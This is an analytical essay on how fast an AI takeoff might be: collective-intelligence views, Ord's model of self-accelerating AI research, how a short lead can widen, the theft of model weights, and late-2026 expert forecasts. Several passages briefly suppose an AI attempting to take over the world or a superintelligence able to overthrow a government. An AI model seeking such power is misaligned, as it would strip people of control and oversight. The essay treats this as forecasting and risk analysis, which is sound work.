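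Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Ngo stresses that these are rough guesses, and came away from the analysis only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. Smooth progress can also be fast. Ngo notes that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts.

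### A takeoff of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city". They argue that every earlier leap came from a new form of social organisation, such as larger primate groups, language and writing. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe.

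Their most interesting evidence is an earlier study by two of them, which found that single models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems by simulating a debate in which different perspectives raise questions, disagree and check one another. This behavior became more common when developers rewarded correct answers, even though nobody trained the models to debate. The models did better when the researchers deliberately encouraged it.

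This suggests that argument helps reasoning, but not that intelligence will be spread over many independent minds. Whoever owns a model also owns the debate inside it, and can copy all the participants at once. Evans and colleagues also mention Moltbook as an early glimpse of the society they have in mind, although its agents mostly ignored one another. But they recognise that a society needs more than a large population, and they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. These institutions would have defined roles, like those in a courtroom.

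Henrich is more tentative. In the interview *Joseph Henrich* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AIs could share everything they know, run in huge numbers and learn every field at once, so that people would look to them like the isolated Tasmanians. Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain but worried about what such a system might lose. Many innovations began as copying errors, and others came from chance meetings. Researchers who tracked phones in Silicon Valley found that companies cited one another's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force human societies to try new things, and a very uniform population of AIs might not get enough of these shocks.

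Patel replied that AI could explore more alternatives than people can. A company made of AIs could copy a successful team exactly, including the way it makes decisions, and then try thousands of variations. Henrich found this interesting but said that a perfect copy may no longer suit the circumstances ten years later. Having many different variants could solve that problem. Henrich also said he had no strong opinions on the subject, so his remarks are not a forecast. Still, they show that the spread view needn't predict a slow takeoff, because if humanity's power comes from numbers, connections and accurate copying, AI can have far more of all three.

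### How fast the world answers

*Limits to Learning* also starts from Henrich but reaches a much more cautious conclusion. It argues that nobody, however intelligent, can know how to do something new without first gathering information from the world. The engineers behind the Moon landings had to blow up a lot of rockets, even though they could build on millennia of knowledge. An AI that tried to take over the world would also have to fail first, and people would notice.

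Given a choice between an IQ of 200 and all the research papers of the next fifty years, most scientists would probably choose the papers. But this choice doesn't distinguish the two views very well, because somebody has to come up with the ideas in those papers before anyone can read them.

*Limits to Learning* makes an exception for Go, where a program can produce unlimited information by playing against itself. The results of 2026 show that the exception extends well beyond Go. Proof checkers provide the same kind of unlimited feedback in mathematics, as do tests in much of programming. The paper's argument is stronger where the answer has to come from a laboratory, a factory or a group of people.

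A new battery might take 1,000 tests to develop, each lasting a week. If each test depends on the result of the one before, the work will take about 19 years, and more copies of the AI can't shorten it. If the tests are independent, a large enough laboratory can run them all in the same week. A more intelligent designer might need only 50 tests, which would take about a year even if they were run one after another. But neither more copies nor greater intelligence would shorten the individual tests, because a battery can only charge and wear out so fast.

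### When AI research speeds itself up

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how a steady process can suddenly take off. Enrico Fermi's team ran the reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium, at the University of Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. While each splitting atom caused fewer than one other to split, on average, the radiation rose a little and levelled off each time the team pulled out a control rod. When the average reached 1.0006, the radiation began doubling every two minutes. The same threshold, an average of one, decides whether an invention spreads in Henrich's model.

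The reaction was fast because each round was short. At 0.06 percent growth a round, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, so a round must have lasted around a tenth of a second. If an AI company improved its models by 0.06 percent in each round of research, and a round took three months, the models would take almost 290 years to become twice as good.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out when AI research would speed itself up. The starting point is the growth model that Jones uses. Let *A* be the number of AI researchers that a given amount of computing can run, and *C* the amount of computing. Research effort is then *C* × *A*, and, leaving units aside, the yearly growth rate of *A* is

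*C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder improvements become. When *A* doubles, the company has twice as many researchers, which multiplies what they achieve by 2^λ, but the next improvement is 2^β times as hard. If computing is fixed, growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β and slows down when λ is less than β.

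The table shows what happens if the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

| λ | β | Months for each of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 12, 6.9, 4.0, 2.3 | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 20 years |

Ten doublings, which make the AI about a thousand times as efficient, take nearly nine times as long with a β of 1.2 as with 0.2. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for computer chips corresponds to a β of 0.2, and their estimate for the whole American economy to one above 3, so we can't tell from history which side of the line AI research will be on. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to settle the question if the true values are close to the line. The comparison between the first two rows also matters for the spread view, because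 if copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, λ will be low and the feedback will be weaker than we would expect from the number of copies.

In the first row, each doubling takes about 57 percent as long as the one before. If doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, *A* would become infinite after about 28 months, which is the mathematical meaning of a "singularity". Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

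If each doubling takes some minimum time, *A* can't become infinite in a finite time, but a takeoff is still possible. If no doubling in the first row could take less than a month, ten doublings would take 2.6 years instead of 2.3. After that, *A* would still double every month until the improvements ran out. Ord thinks a similar path is plausible, in which growth speeds up as AI replaces people in the research, settles at a much faster steady rate, and finally levels off near some limit.

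Although this is a model of an intelligence explosion, the AI researchers in it don't become more intelligent. A company only learns to run more of them on the same computers. Ord notes that AIs could also work on making their successors smarter, so the model may understate what is possible. It may also overstate it, because Erdil and Barnett stress that researchers also need computing power for experiments.

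### How a short delay can become a large lead

The feedback condition determines how fast a leader could improve, but a local takeoff also depends on how quickly others follow. Ord points out that a rival a few months behind falls further behind in ability when progress speeds up.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, estimates that effective computing grows about tenfold a year. This combines yearly growth by a factor of 1.5 in computing per dollar, 2.5 in investment and 3 in the efficiency of algorithms, which multiply to about 11, rounded down to 10. At that rate, a company three months ahead has about 1.8 times as much effective computing as its follower. If AI made everything go ten times as fast, three months would contain two and a half years of ordinary progress, and the leader would have more than 300 times as much. The real difference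 would be smaller because chip factories can't speed up that much, and effective computing isn't the same as ability. Still, if progress sped up enough, a three-month delay that seems harmless today could become decisive.

The delay might also get shorter. A follower that copies the leader's weights catches up with that version almost at once, while one that has to rediscover the methods needs good AI researchers of its own. Secrecy would therefore matter far more than it does now. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the takeoff, and the American companies could no longer slow down if their models began to go wrong. Spread would then prevent one company or country from dominating but make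 everybody less safe.

Copying can concentrate power as well as spread it. In a guest post for the debate, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman considers an economy of software copies of human brains that compete for the same hardware. The best programmer among them could be copied to fill every programming job, whereas a human programmer can fill only one. Even if that programmer were only slightly better than the others, its owners could outbid everyone else for computers until its copies had replaced nearly all the other programmers. AI models that are only slightly worse than the best one could be replaced in the same way, provided the best model's owner can get enough computers and keep others from copying it.

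So far, a few companies are getting a large share of the computers. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the ideas behind AI leaked and became common knowledge, the companies with the most computers could still run the most copies of an AI.

### The predictions and the evidence so far

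Each view implies what the pace of takeoff should depend on, but not when takeoff will happen. The expectations in the table follow from those factors.

| | Generation view | Spread view | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sudden once AI can find important new ideas about AI | Faster as AIs keep and share more of what they learn | Very fast in mathematics, mixed in AI research, hard to see in the economy |
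| Concentration of power | One project may pull far ahead with ideas its rivals lack | Leaders stay only slightly ahead unless they can prevent leaks | Followers are months behind, but computing is concentrated |
| More copies or smarter models | Smarter models | More copies, if they differ and share what they find | Single agents have solved open problems, while a huge network of agents hardly collaborated |
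| Main bottleneck | Ideas that require several changes at once | Secrecy, lost knowledge, too little variety and slow adoption | New ideas in AI research, adoption in most of the economy |

The speed of AI's progress in mathematics fits the generation view better than most people would have expected two years ago. An AI that only passed on what people already knew could not have produced those results. But mathematics also gives AI the best conditions for accumulating knowledge, because it has a written record and reliable ways to check results.

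The short delay between leaders and followers supports Hanson, though only under present conditions. Most of the leading methods are widely known, and companies sell access to their models, which lets rivals learn from them. A company that believed a takeoff had begun might stop publishing its methods and selling access to its models. If followers then fell years behind, this would confirm that leaks had kept the leaders from pulling ahead. If followers kept up, that would suggest that several groups can find the same ideas independently, as Darwin and Wallace did.

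Companies are getting both more copies and smarter models, which makes it hard to compare the value of the two. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold. For every AI running today, there could then be more copies than there are people. By Wentworth's arithmetic, even that many copies would add little to a blind search that gives no partial credit, but they would help enormously with a problem they could divide up or solve step by step.

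The tests on Moltbook can't show which matters more. A better test would compare one very capable model with a well-organised team of weaker ones on different kinds of problems, with the same computing budget for the model as for the whole team.

People make opposite forecasts from some of the same evidence because they disagree about which bottleneck comes next. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. That progress will make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't think it will change the nature of the models. As the engineering gets easier, good ideas will become more valuable than good execution. Someone can therefore consider new ideas all-important and still not expect a takeoff, if they doubt that AI will supply them.

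### Forecasts from late 2026

The progress in mathematics convinced Patel that AI will supply them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dated 13 November, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

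Patel's argument depends on AI research being enough like mathematics. Some of it is, because a company can measure whether a change makes training faster. But a researcher also has to decide what is worth measuring and notice when a better score doesn't mean a better model. Patel (2026) also acknowledges, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how useful they are at work. The forecast could still be right despite this objection if AIs can do enough research without those abilities to find out how to add them.

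*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion on 27 November between Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected human-level AI to take another three decades. Erdil, one of the better-known sceptics, now expects it sooner, although "full automation" and "human-level AI" may not mean exactly the same thing.

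Christiano once argued that AI would improve smoothly, but his forecast is one of the most alarming. He told Patel that on the current path, with no slowdown, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

These numbers are personal judgements, and the forecasters have no record of past takeoffs to draw on. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities aren't very far apart and that society needs a plan in either case. Their predictions for 2027 differ more clearly. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and AI-controlled robots that can fold laundry about as fast as a person.
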